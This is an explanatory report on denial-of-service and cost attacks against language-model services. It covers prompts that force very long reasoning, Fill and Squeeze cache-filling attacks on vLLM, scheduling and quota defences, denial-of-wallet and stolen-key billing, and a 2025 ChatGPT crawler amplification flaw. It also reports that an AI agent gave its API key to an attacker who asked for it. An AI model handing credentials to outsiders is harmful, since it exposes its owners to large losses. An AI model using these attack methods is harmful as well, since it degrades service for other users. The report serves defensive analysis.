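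Simple comparisons like random words show how much an attacker could achieve without any search. Manu and colleagues write that their breeding method beat every simple alternative on all three models they tried, but their figures don't quite support this. On a DeepSeek coding model, the bred strings averaged 0.49 and random words 0.50, though the strings did better, at 0.59, when attached to ordinary instructions.

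Some models in the benchmark only continue text and were never trained to answer a question and stop. A chat version of Llama 2 had an average OGF of 0.50 and no stalls against the trained attacker, making it much more resistant than a smaller version without chat training. OGF also makes long outputs look small for models with large context windows. Phi-3's score of 2.70 corresponds to about 11,000 tokens, but a model with a context window of a million tokens would score about 0.01 for the same output. Manu and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and context windows under 32,000 tokens.

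### From a research server to a commercial service

The figures for Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 show that large commercial models write very long answers to some short prompts. The Chatter Attack had a weaker effect on such models. Strings that Miao and colleagues found on small open models roughly doubled the output of OpenAI's o3 on grade-school problems, from 363 tokens to 798, and lengthened DeepSeek-R1's answers by about a quarter. They also searched for strings directly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its answers grew twelvefold on the grade-school problems but only about threefold on harder tasks, where they were already long.

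None of these papers measured whether other customers of a commercial service had to wait longer. Such a test would risk causing those delays. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries and ran the stress tests on their own machines. They reported the attack to the providers in October 2025.

The missing measurement matters because extra work doesn't always cause a failure. According to Gu and colleagues, the outcome depends on how much spare capacity the system has, whether existing limits cut the work short, and whether delays pile up or spread through shared equipment. The research servers had little spare capacity. The four consumer cards in the ThinkTrap test also ran the Transformers library, which is mainly used for experiments, not for serving many users. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time, so a long answer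 delays every request behind it. Commercial services usually batch requests continuously and spread them over many machines.

An attacker also has to do much more to make up the same percentage of traffic on a large service. Ten percent is two requests a minute on a server that receives 20, but 100,000 on a service that receives a million. Suppose the provider lets each account use 100,000 output tokens a minute, enough for about five answers of the average length that the attack puzzles produced. The attacker would then need nearly 20,000 accounts, and more if the limit were lower. The attack would be easier if the provider ran a less popular model on only a few machines, or if the service was already short of capacity.

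The results also depend on what honest users are assumed to ask. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, 10% attack traffic took up 64% of the computing time when answers could run to 32K tokens. All the honest requests were simple factual questions. Going by the average lengths in the table above, attack puzzles would account for 64% of the tokens in that mix, but only 15% if honest users were asking for help with competition maths.

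### Defences and what they cost honest users

The most direct defence is to lower the maximum output length. With 10% attack traffic, Liu and colleagues found that the simulated server handled 50% fewer honest requests under a cap of 32K tokens, 34% fewer under 8K and 28% fewer under 4K. But on Li and colleagues' four graphics cards, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, a cap of 256 still left the server slow, and only a cap of 128, about a hundred words, kept it stable.

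A cap leaves some honest users with unfinished answers. The models in the table averaged almost 12,000 tokens on competition maths, so a cap of 8,000 would cut off many solutions before the result. A cap must also apply to the right work. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. For example, a limit on only the visible answer would not shorten the reasoning before it.

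Miao and colleagues compared many defences on their small server, where attacks made up 10% of the traffic and were spread over 20 accounts. The table gives some of the results.

| | Requests in progress | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Request and token limits per user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
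| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Detecting repetition | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Judging whether reasoning is excessive | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

The per-user limits made little difference because the attack stayed far below them. It sent two queries a minute from 20 accounts, so each account sent only one query every ten minutes, while the limit was 10,000 tokens a minute. The same kind of limit would be more effective for a larger service, where an attacker needs much more traffic. However, a token limit restricts honest users with long tasks just as much as attackers.

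Miao and colleagues explain the odd result for stopping answers early by saying that later attack queries took up the freed capacity. But requests arrived at a roughly fixed rate, so ending some sooner should have left fewer in progress, not more. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and the result may be a quirk of the test.

A scheduler can also apply token limits. Li and colleagues tested a system that generates a fixed number of tokens for each request, then pauses the request and sends it to the back of the queue. On a server with eight processors, this kept the service running during an attack by one user. Honest users with long problems had to queue repeatedly, and several attackers together could still cause long delays. Li and colleagues nevertheless think every hosted service should have such a scheduler.

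Detecting repetition catches answers stuck in a literal loop, but ThinkTrap and the Chatter Attack mostly produce answers that repeat the same ideas in different words. In the test by Li and colleagues, the service still collapsed after several tens of attack prompts, and checking every answer slowed it from the start. In the Chatter Attack test, the detector triggered only ten times and caught fewer than 5% of the attacks.

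A provider can also try to limit the model's reasoning. Miao and colleagues tested two methods that instruct the model to reason briefly and one that monitors its output and intervenes. These cut the average answer under attack from 13,346 tokens to between 5,088 and 7,809, still at least twelve times the normal length. Accuracy on the attacked questions fell from 70% to between 25% and 56%. The researchers don't report how the same methods affected ordinary questions.

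Providers could also have a second model judge whether the reasoning is excessive. The judge in the Chatter Attack test missed up to 66% of attack answers, and it read each answer only after the server had finished the work. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to read just the first 2,000 tokens, early enough to save most of the computing cost. It flagged 1.3% of attack answers and 1.1% of honest maths answers, so it could barely tell them apart. A stronger model might do better, but the provider would have to pay to run it on every long answer.

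## Crowding other users out of shared memory

A very long answer also fills up the KV cache, the memory that all open requests share. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, first published in February 2026 and revised in October, Wang and colleagues attack the software that allocates this memory. Their attack, Fill and Squeeze, can work with plain requests for long answers, which look like any other customer's requests.

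### Admission and eviction

Wang and colleagues tested version 0.11.2 of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with its default settings. No quota limits how much of the shared memory one customer can hold. The scheduler admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit into the free memory, the scheduler stops without checking the smaller requests behind it. A short question can therefore be stuck behind a long document even when there is room for the question, a problem engineers call head-of-line blocking.

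Memory can also run out later, because the requests already running keep growing. The scheduler then evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. Current versions of vLLM discard the evicted request's stored results, so once there is room again, the processor must reprocess the prompt and everything the model had already written before the answer can continue. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, recomputing is the default because it has less overhead in the current design than moving the results to slower memory and back. The guide recommends that operators who see many evictions provide more memory or run fewer requests at once.

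These rules are reasonable for honest customers. Serving requests in strict order prevents short requests from delaying a long one indefinitely, and evicting the newest request protects those that have been running longest.

### Filling and squeezing

In the first stage, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers until the memory is nearly full. The next request in the queue no longer fits, so everyone behind it waits. In the second stage, the attacker keeps the memory nearly full with smaller requests, so a little extra demand is enough to cause an eviction. The evicted request may belong to another user, and redoing it can take far more computation than the attacker's request added. In the worst case, this computation grows with the square of the evicted request's length, though common optimisations reduce it.

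An outside customer can't see how full the memory is, but everyone's text arrives more slowly as the memory fills. Wang and colleagues estimate memory use from the timing of the replies the attacker receives, after calibrating on a similar machine running the same kind of model.

They also tested the stages separately on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The full attack made honest users wait an average of 12.1 seconds for the first token. Long requests alone raised the wait to 3.6 seconds, and small requests alone had no effect on it because the memory never filled up.

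### The measured slowdown

The main tests used three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single Nvidia L40S processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Short instructions from a public dataset, sent at random times, simulated honest traffic. Wang and colleagues compared their attack with three earlier ones that lengthen answers. Engorgio makes the marker that ends an answer less likely, LoopLLM makes the model repeat itself, and ExtendAttack disguises parts of a question in a code that the model must laboriously decode. They sent the earlier attacks at fixed intervals, without adjusting to the state of the memory.

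The table shows how long honest users waited for the first token, in seconds, averaged over five runs. The figure in brackets is the attacker's estimated bill for a run, based on commercial API prices.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 ($1.18) | 0.13 ($0.83) | 0.10 ($1.17) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 ($0.80) | 3.46 ($0.71) | 1.07 ($1.06) |
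| ExtendAttack | 0.85 ($0.92) | 10.55 ($0.68) | 13.29 ($0.85) |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 ($0.75) | 97.83 ($0.67) | 5.31 ($0.95) |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 ($0.42) | 104.50 ($0.46) | 16.08 ($0.86) |

On Gemma, plain requests made the wait more than 700 times as long as normal. The advantage over earlier attacks is smaller and less consistent. The stronger version of Fill and Squeeze made the wait about 20 times as long as the most effective earlier attack did on Qwen and 10 times as long on Gemma, but only 1.2 times as long on the DeepSeek model. On the DeepSeek model, the plain version did worse than ExtendAttack alone and cost more.

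The averages also don't show how unevenly the delay was spread. In the plain-request attack on Qwen, the slowest 1% of honest requests waited about 400 seconds or more, which accounts for over a third of the 11-second average. On Gemma the delay was much more widespread, with an average of 98 seconds and a 99th percentile of 168. Answers that had already started also slowed down, on Qwen from about 29 tokens a second to 5.

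The attack that cost less than a dollar disrupted only one processor. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over two, four and eight processors without strengthening the attack, waits were considerably shorter with four processors than with two, and the attack no longer worked with eight. An attacker could spend more to fill the larger memory. The attack cost about 40% less when honest traffic, modelled on real usage records, already filled part of the memory.

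Wang and colleagues measured the slowdowns in the table on their own machines and didn't attack any live service. With an industry partner, they also observed a commercial deployment of a much larger Qwen model to test whether an outsider could estimate its memory use. Their estimates fell in the right band 87% of the time in the laboratory, 77% on one production server, and 68% when requests alternated between two. An attacker might therefore be able to monitor a real service, though less reliably than in the laboratory.

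### Whether batching blunts earlier attacks

Wang and colleagues describe earlier attacks based on long answers as "largely ineffective" against modern serving software. They attribute this to continuous batching, which lets short requests start and finish while a long answer is still being generated. They estimate the average delay to a new request as roughly the time needed to read the attacker's prompt, divided by the number of requests the processor handles at once. With 16 requests and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, the delay is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes. The estimate assumes that the server has free memory and isn't close to full load.

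Engorgio's results fit this argument. In the Qwen test, 4,613 attack requests didn't lengthen the wait for the first token, although text arrived 28% more slowly. The Chatter Attack test on a small server also fits, because most of the cache stayed free and users wouldn't have noticed the longer wait.

The other two earlier attacks, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, were exceptions because they filled the memory through long answers alone, without trying to time their requests. On Gemma, each caused more than 3,000 evictions, over twice as many as either version of Fill and Squeeze. ExtendAttack made honest users wait about 80 times as long as normal on Gemma and more than 160 times as long on the DeepSeek model.

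Earlier attacks worked even better against SGLang, another popular serving program. On Gemma, LoopLLM produced an average wait of 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens for each request it admits, so requests that might run long use up the available room before they generate any output.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues make. Batching protects other users from a long answer as long as there is memory to spare, and well-timed requests can use up that memory more efficiently than a steady stream. In their survey of such attacks, Gu and colleagues likewise limit the finding to the batching configurations that Wang and colleagues tested.

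### Quotas, length caps and smarter admission

Wang and colleagues name several measures that would weaken their attack, including a memory quota for each customer, set low enough that no single customer can fill the pool. The quota has to apply to the person or company behind the accounts, not to each account separately. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes such a system for machines that several departments of an organisation share, dividing the total cache among departments and each department's share among its users' sessions. With fixed quotas, however, some memory may sit unused while a busy customer waits.

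The scheduler could also skip a request that doesn't fit and admit a smaller one behind it. The large request would no longer block the queue, but it might wait indefinitely, and an attacker could switch to sending small requests. Evicting the request that holds the most memory would hit attackers more often, but it would also hit honest customers with long documents. Wang and colleagues discuss both ideas without testing them.

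On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack didn't increase the wait for the first token, which the researchers attribute to a limit of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to stop early. They describe the remaining slowdown as minimal, but text still arrived about 40% more slowly than without an attack. They don't consider strict length limits a lasting solution, because customers increasingly want models to handle very long texts. A provider could also release text in larger pieces, which would hide the timing that the attacker relies on and make the attack less efficient.

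Some newer schedulers predict how long each answer will be and serve the shortest first. Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, show that customers can manipulate these predictions. Adding a string of odd words to a request lowered its predicted length by up to 83%, and manipulated requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average. Finding the string required full access to the model and the predictor, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have. Sorting the predictions into a few broad groups reduced the advantage.

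### Fair scheduling by counting tokens

Fair scheduling decides whose turn it is by how much service each customer has already had. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, describe a method called the Virtual Token Counter. It works as follows:

1. The scheduler keeps a counter for each customer, starting at zero.
2. When there is room for another request, the scheduler finds the waiting customer with the lowest counter and admits that customer's oldest request.
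3. It adds one point to the counter for each input token at admission, and two points for each output token as the model writes it. Output counts double because it usually costs more to produce.
4. When a customer with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the scheduler raises their counter to the lowest counter among the customers already waiting, unless it is higher already. Nobody can save up credit by staying away.

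Suppose customer A queues ten requests, each with 100 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Customer B then queues ten requests behind them, each with 100 input tokens and 150 output tokens. Each of A's requests counts as 100 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,100 points, and each of B's counts as 100 + 2 × 150 = 400. For simplicity, the server handles one request at a time and starts once both customers' requests are in the queue.

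| Requests served | A's counter | B's counter |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| One from A | 2,100 | 0 |
| Six from B | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| One from A | 4,200 | 2,400 |
| The last four from B | 4,200 | 4,000 |

B has all ten answers after the server has completed only two of A's requests. If the server had handled requests in order of arrival, B would have waited for all ten of A's before getting any answer. Once B's requests are done, A has the server to itself, so no capacity is wasted. If B comes back when A's counter has reached 12,600 and A still has requests waiting, B's counter rises from 4,000 to 12,600, and the two compete as equals again.

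A real server runs many requests together, so the counters can drift apart while answers are in progress. Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. If A and B both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive in it, measured in points, differs by at most

2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M),

where w_in and w_out are the points per input and output token, L is the longest allowed prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. Their test server had room for 10,000 tokens, which gives a limit of 40,000 points. The limit stays the same whether the period lasts a minute or a day.

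In one experiment, a customer sent 30 requests a minute, less than half of what the server could handle, while another sent more and more. The first customer's response time barely changed. Sheng and colleagues also replayed real chatbot traffic with 27 simulated customers. The counter reduced the average gap in service by 42% compared with serving requests in order of arrival, with no loss of throughput. A limit of five requests a minute per customer reduced the gap by 81%, but the server then processed less than half as many tokens because it turned away requests that it had room for.

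Wang and colleagues say that fair scheduling would remove most of the waiting at the head of the queue in a Fill and Squeeze attack. It wouldn't free the memory that the attacker's running requests already hold, so other users' text could still arrive slowly. The fairness guarantee also assumes that the scheduler never evicts a running request, but the attack's second stage provokes evictions. An attacker can also reduce other users' guaranteed share by opening extra accounts. If an attacker has nine accounts and there is one honest customer, a scheduler that treats each account as a customer guarantees the honest one only a tenth of the service.

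Tokens are also an imperfect measure of service. *Equinox* (2025) criticises the counter for treating many short requests and a few long ones as equal if their token totals match. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, note that a token takes more resources to process in a long conversation, and that delays add up for agents, programs that call a model many times to complete one task. They measure an agent's slowdown by dividing the time its model calls take on a shared server, including waiting, by the time they would take on an otherwise idle one. Their scheduler favours the agents that have fallen furthest behind their fair share. It reduced the worst slowdowns, measured at the 99th percentile, by an average of 44%, with throughput between 92% and 127% of the comparison system's.

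*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a valid type of request that disrupts the program loop in which the scheduler runs. Other users' waits rose from milliseconds to seconds. The usual remedies for head-of-line blocking don't address this problem, because it doesn't come from the order in which the scheduler serves requests.

Fair scheduling is available, but operators often have to enable it. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues still described vLLM and SGLang as serving requests in order of arrival. An operator can add fairness in the software that distributes requests among servers. The open-source program llm-d can keep a separate queue for each customer, but according to llm-d's *Flow Control*, operators have to switch the feature on. Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* explains that the system groups requests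 by the credentials they arrive with. Strict fairness lowers total throughput when the servers are full, because the scheduler can't always pick the request that would make the best use of the hardware, so llm-d favours throughput by default. Customers who can't accept the risk can pay for isolation. Lee and colleagues found providers selling options that ranged from discounted shared capacity to processors reserved for a single customer.

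## What an attack costs the provider, the customer and the attacker

Long answers and full caches use up processor time. Processor time has a market price, so anyone can roughly estimate what an attack costs.

### The price of a token

The basic formula is

cost per token = hourly price of the processors / tokens they produce in an hour.

An index of actual rentals put the price of an Nvidia H100 processor at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a machine with eight H100s costs 8 × $2.74 = $21.92 an hour. If it generates 2,500 tokens a second across all the requests in its batch, it produces 2,500 × 3,600 = 9 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $2.44 per million. The speed is an assumption, and the real one varies widely with the model and the size of the batch.

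At this rate, a 500-token answer costs about 0.12 cents and a 30,000-token answer about 7.3 cents. At the higher median advertised price for an H100, $3.53 an hour, they would cost 0.16 and 9.4 cents. Amplification here means the cost of an attack answer divided by the cost of a normal one. It is 60 at either price because it depends only on the lengths of the answers.

Seven cents is not much money, but the attack has a larger effect on capacity. Twenty 30,000-token answers a minute require 10,000 tokens a second, four times the machine's capacity. Twenty 500-token answers a minute would use less than 7% of that capacity. If the provider adds no hardware, each minute of the attack adds three minutes of work to the queue. After ten minutes, the attack alone has created a backlog of half an hour.

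The formula underestimates the cost of long answers because it leaves out the growing KV cache. However, a provider that has already rented its processors pays the same whether they are busy or idle, so an attack in a quiet hour may add almost nothing to its costs. During a busy hour, the attack displaces other customers' work.

Newer processors are faster but more expensive. Nvidia's B200 was priced at $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It would have to generate about three and a half times as many tokens an hour as an H100 to match the H100's cost per token at the October price.

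### Why adding processors is a poor defence

Operators of ordinary websites can often withstand an attack by adding servers. The software developer Kaplan-Moss ranks denial-of-service risks by the attacker's leverage, or how much damage they can do with few resources. If attackers must spend thousands of dollars to bring down one server, he argues, "you can probably scale up faster than they can", and he is more willing to accept the risk.

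His argument works best when another server is cheap and available. A small web server costs a few cents an hour, and a cloud company can usually start one within minutes. Another machine like the one in the example costs $21.92 an hour and may not be available to rent. Processors have been getting scarcer and more expensive. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia processor models by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026. In *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, Scott (2026) took the increase as a sign of a worsening shortage.

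A new machine also needs a copy of the model before it can answer requests. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Loading that much data takes time, and an attack may fill the queue before the machine is ready.

A provider could absorb the example attack without slowing anyone down by keeping four spare machines running, which would cost about $770,000 a year at the October price. Serving the attack costs about $88 an hour, so the reserve would pay for itself only if attacks were very frequent or outages very expensive. Providers can reduce the waste by giving the spare machines work that can wait and pausing it when demand jumps. Large providers can also share one reserve among many models and customers.

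Even then, the attacker can respond by sending 40 requests a minute instead of 20. Whether this is worthwhile for the attacker depends on who pays for the extra tokens.

### Who pays under each arrangement

The table covers one hour of the example attack. The attacker gets 1,200 answers, or 36 million tokens. Generating them takes four machines and costs the provider about $88. The subscription price of $20 a month and the metered price of $10 per million output tokens are round numbers for illustration, and prompts are treated as free.

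| | Attacker pays | Someone else pays | Provider's income minus hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nothing | Nobody | −$88 |
| Flat subscription | $20 for the month | Nobody | −$68 |
| Metered access | $360 | Nobody | +$272 |
| Stolen access key | Nothing for the tokens | The key's owner, $360 | +$272, or −$88 if the provider cancels the bill |
| An outside developer's app | Nothing | The developer, $360 | +$272 |

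The table leaves out rate limits, which would make the attack harder. Anthropic limits its lowest standard tier to 100,000 output tokens a minute, so the attacker would need six accounts at that tier to keep up this pace.

Free use is the worst case for the provider, since it brings in no money and the attacker's main expense is opening enough accounts to get around the limits. A $20 subscription covers the hardware for only about 270 of these answers, which an attacker would use up in less than 14 minutes. An honest subscriber with many hard problems can also cost more than they pay, so providers have reason to limit heavy use even without attacks.

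With metered access, the attacker in the example pays about four times what the provider spends. The provider profits from every answer it sells to the attacker, but other customers have to wait. The provider could still lose money overall if those customers leave. Filling one machine costs the attacker $90 an hour, so filling 1,000 would cost $90,000 an hour, or less if honest customers were already using most of the capacity. Few people would spend that much of their own money to slow down a chatbot, but an attacker spending someone else's money might.

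An attacker can target a developer whose app uses a hosted AI service. Suppose a shop puts a free chatbot on its website and pays an AI company for each token its visitors use. The AI company normally applies one rate limit to the shop's whole account. An attacker who poses as a visitor can therefore run up the shop's bill and use up the allowance that every other visitor depends on. The shop has to set its own limits for each visitor, because the AI company may be unable to tell visitors apart.

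### Denial of wallet

Security engineers call an attack meant to run up the victim's bill a "denial of wallet". It exploits the way cloud services add capacity to meet demand. A fixed set of servers would slow down or fail under the extra requests, but a service that buys computation as needed may keep working normally while its bill rises.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, one of ten entries in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing until the costs become unsustainable for "the provider". OWASP writes mainly for people who build applications, and the AI company's customers pay per use. In most cases, "the provider" is therefore better understood as the business offering the application, such as a shop with a chatbot, than as the company that runs the model.

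The entry covers any application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Besides denial of wallet, it includes floods of requests, oversized inputs, unusually demanding questions and distillation, though distillation isn't a denial-of-service attack. The recommended defences include limits on input size, request quotas, timeouts and limits on queued work, but not a cap on spending.

In the new edition of its list, published in August, OWASP (2026) moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth, the largest rise of any entry. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now focuses on cost asymmetry, where attackers cause expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". The idea is older than language models. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for products that let an adversary consume excessive resources without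 investing "equivalent work".

The new edition also addresses the growing use of reasoning models, and of agents that may turn one request into many operations. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now recommends controls that count tokens as well as requests, hard spending caps, and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent from calling itself or repeating a task indefinitely.

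Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and a collection of recorded incidents carries the rest, so the higher rank doesn't measure how often these attacks happen. Among the arrangements in the table, the claim about negligible cost is true for free use, stolen keys and outside apps, but not for attackers who pay the metered price themselves.

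### Stolen access keys

An API key works like a password for a paid account, so anyone who has a copy can usually spend the owner's money. In 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig discovered attackers using language models through stolen credentials and called the practice "LLMjacking". The thieves usually want to use the model or sell access to it, so they have no reason to make the service unavailable. But the owner faces the same bill as in a deliberate denial-of-wallet attack, and the theft can also use up their rate limit.

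METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of such a theft. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that was reachable from the internet but was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written app silently turned off the login requirement. An attacker found the machine and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent provided.

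Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day (METR, 2026). METR didn't have to pay because the models' developer had given it the credits for free. The developer bore the cost, though it probably spent less than $600,000 on computation if the estimate uses customer prices.

METR was slow to notice for several reasons. Its normal work uses huge numbers of tokens and produces many misleading error messages, so heavy use didn't stand out. Its dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. Because the credits were free, no bill arrived to alert it. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time.

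METR's account is more credible than most estimates in this field because METR was admitting its own lapse and had no security product to sell. But METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, and it made minor wording changes after several of them read a draft. It also doesn't name the company that supplied the credits.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has reported even larger bills, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). It found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. At the metered price in the example, $100,000 would buy as many tokens as 46 of the eight-processor machines can generate in a day. Thefts on this scale could therefore take up a noticeable amount of capacity as well as cost money.

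Google has a commercial interest in these figures, and its *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) includes an invitation to contact Mandiant about its services. Still, the charges come from incidents that Mandiant investigated. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) gave a figure of more than $100,000 a day, but as a potential cost to victims.

Stolen access can be very cheap to buy. Some criminals specialise in combining access from many accounts and reselling it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and which Google believes runs on stolen keys. A buyer could attack an AI service by sending expensive requests through such a reseller for far less than the metered price, at least until the owners of the keys noticed.

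Small customers can face bills far beyond their means. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose key was allegedly stolen in February 2026. Their bill, usually $180 a month, grew to about $82,000 in two days, and they said Google had not offered to reduce it. The story comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers. In another case, described in the forum post *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, Google's support staff told a customer that unintended use generally counts as "valid usage" unless Google caused it.

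Some owners didn't know that their keys could run up AI charges. Google Cloud uses the same key format for several services, and customers had long used these keys simply to identify their projects. The owners of a family tyre shop in Brazil wrote in their post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, that they were billed about $14,000 after a key made for Google Maps also gained access to Gemini. They wrote that Google's deadline for restricting such keys came nine days after the charges.

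### What spending caps can and cannot do

Customers can protect themselves with alerts, which warn them when spending passes a set amount, or with hard caps, which stop further use. An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. A hard cap works automatically but depends on up-to-date billing information.

Billing data can arrive late. The tyre shop's owners say theirs took ten hours to appear. At $100,000 a day, the fastest rate Mandiant reported, a thief could spend about $42,000 in that time. Tom's Hardware reports that another Google customer, who had a budget of $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, woke up to a bill of $18,000. The attacker had used a forgotten public key to send 60,000 requests, far fewer than in an ordinary traffic flood, at an average cost of 30 cents each.

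Rate limits act sooner because the service checks them as requests arrive, but they don't limit the total bill. The customer who posted about the billing spike says that someone used their key to send over a billion requests in about a month. Google's rate limits rejected 99% of them, and customers aren't supposed to pay for rejected requests. The remaining 1% still cost $6,909.

A spending cap protects the customer's budget, but it can turn a denial of wallet into an ordinary denial of service, which may also be what the attacker wants. Suppose the shop with the chatbot sets a monthly cap of $1,400. At 30 cents an answer, an attacker could use it up with about 4,700 requests, which would take less than four hours at 20 a minute. The chatbot would then be unavailable to everyone until the next month, unless the shop agreed to spend more.

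Smaller caps for each visitor would make this attack harder, because one person could no longer use up the whole budget. The shop would need to tell visitors apart, for example by requiring them to sign in, and an attacker could still open many accounts. A shop that lets anyone ask a question without signing in has to accept some risk of a large bill or an early shutdown.

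## The ChatGPT crawler flaw of January 2025

Attackers can also use an AI service to disrupt another website. In January 2025 Benjamin Flesch, a security researcher in Germany, reported that one request to a ChatGPT interface could make OpenAI's servers send thousands of requests to a site the sender chose.

### Two missing checks

When ChatGPT cited web pages in an answer, it sent their links to an interface on OpenAI's servers to get information about each page. OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, then visited each link and read the page's title. Flesch noticed the interface while watching the traffic between his browser and ChatGPT, and he says he spotted the flaw in only ten minutes.

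The AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces his advisory, which describes two missing checks. The interface didn't check whether several links led to the same website, even though a link to one site can be written in many ways. It also didn't limit the number of links, so a single request could contain thousands. The crawler then opened a connection for every link, with no limit on how many went to the same site at once.

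### Reflection and amplification

Reflection, or sending an attack through an innocent third party, usually requires the attacker to forge the victim's address. The ChatGPT flaw required no forgery, because the interface normally fetched whatever pages the user listed. The victim would see requests from OpenAI's crawler but could not tell who had sent the list.

Amplification here means the number of requests the crawler makes for each request the attacker sends. Flesch put it at 5,000 in *Comment by bflesch*, posted on the technology forum Hacker News. The attacker opens one connection, while the victim has to handle 5,000. The saving in data is smaller than that ratio suggests because the attacker still has to write out every link, and 5,000 links of 50 characters each come to 250 kilobytes.

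The victim's server may also have to send a lot of data. Flesch found that the crawler downloaded up to 10 megabytes per request when he tested it with a very large file. At that rate, 5,000 requests would total 50 gigabytes, enough to fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for almost seven minutes. This is a maximum, since most web pages are far smaller and an overloaded server would fail to complete many of the downloads.

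Requests came from several address ranges at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which hosted the crawler. CyberInsider notes that attack traffic from legitimate servers is harder for protection services to block, though it advises site owners to limit or block OpenAI's known addresses. The crawler identified itself as ChatGPT-User. According to Akamai, a company that carries and filters web traffic, this program fetches fresh information when ChatGPT's users ask for it. A site that blocked it would lose some visibility in ChatGPT's answers. Flesch adds that blocked requests kept arriving because the crawler didn't stop after its first failed connection to a site.

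The flaw was also a risk for OpenAI, because hosting companies that saw the crawler flooding their customers might block it altogether. Flesch noticed the crawler switching to new address ranges during his tests and guessed that some hosts had already blocked it.

### A week of reports

Flesch reported the flaw to OpenAI, to Microsoft as the owner of the servers, and to Cloudflare, which carries traffic to ChatGPT's website. Two of his reports went through Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which run reward programmes for other companies and screen incoming reports. The table gives his account of the responses, drawn from the advisory and his posts on Hacker News.

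| Where Flesch reported the flaw | What he says happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reward programme, run by Bugcrowd | Bugcrowd's staff did not reproduce the flaw and refused to forward the report |
| OpenAI's e-mail address for security reports | A reply said the mailbox was no longer in use and directed him to Bugcrowd |
| OpenAI's engineers, through the code-sharing site GitHub | No response |
| OpenAI's privacy and support addresses | Replies pointed to a help page; he believed an AI had written them |
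| Microsoft's security and network teams, by e-mail | No response |
| Microsoft's online forms | Microsoft closed the cases |
| Cloudflare's reward programme, run by HackerOne | HackerOne's staff closed the report as "informative" and refused to forward it |

Flesch says that OpenAI, Microsoft and Bugcrowd "thoroughly ignored" the flaw, but the details he gives are more mixed. If Bugcrowd didn't forward the report, OpenAI's security team may never have seen it through that channel. OpenAI was still responsible for how well the arrangement worked, because it had chosen Bugcrowd to receive such reports.

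Microsoft seems to have misunderstood Flesch's report. He used forms meant for reporting DDoS attacks and listed the addresses that had sent traffic to his server. He received a separate e-mail for each address, and about half an hour later another closing each case. Microsoft may have looked for an attack in progress and found only the small amount of traffic from his tests. He accepts that this wouldn't have set off its alarms, but he had also explained the flaw and included code that demonstrated it.

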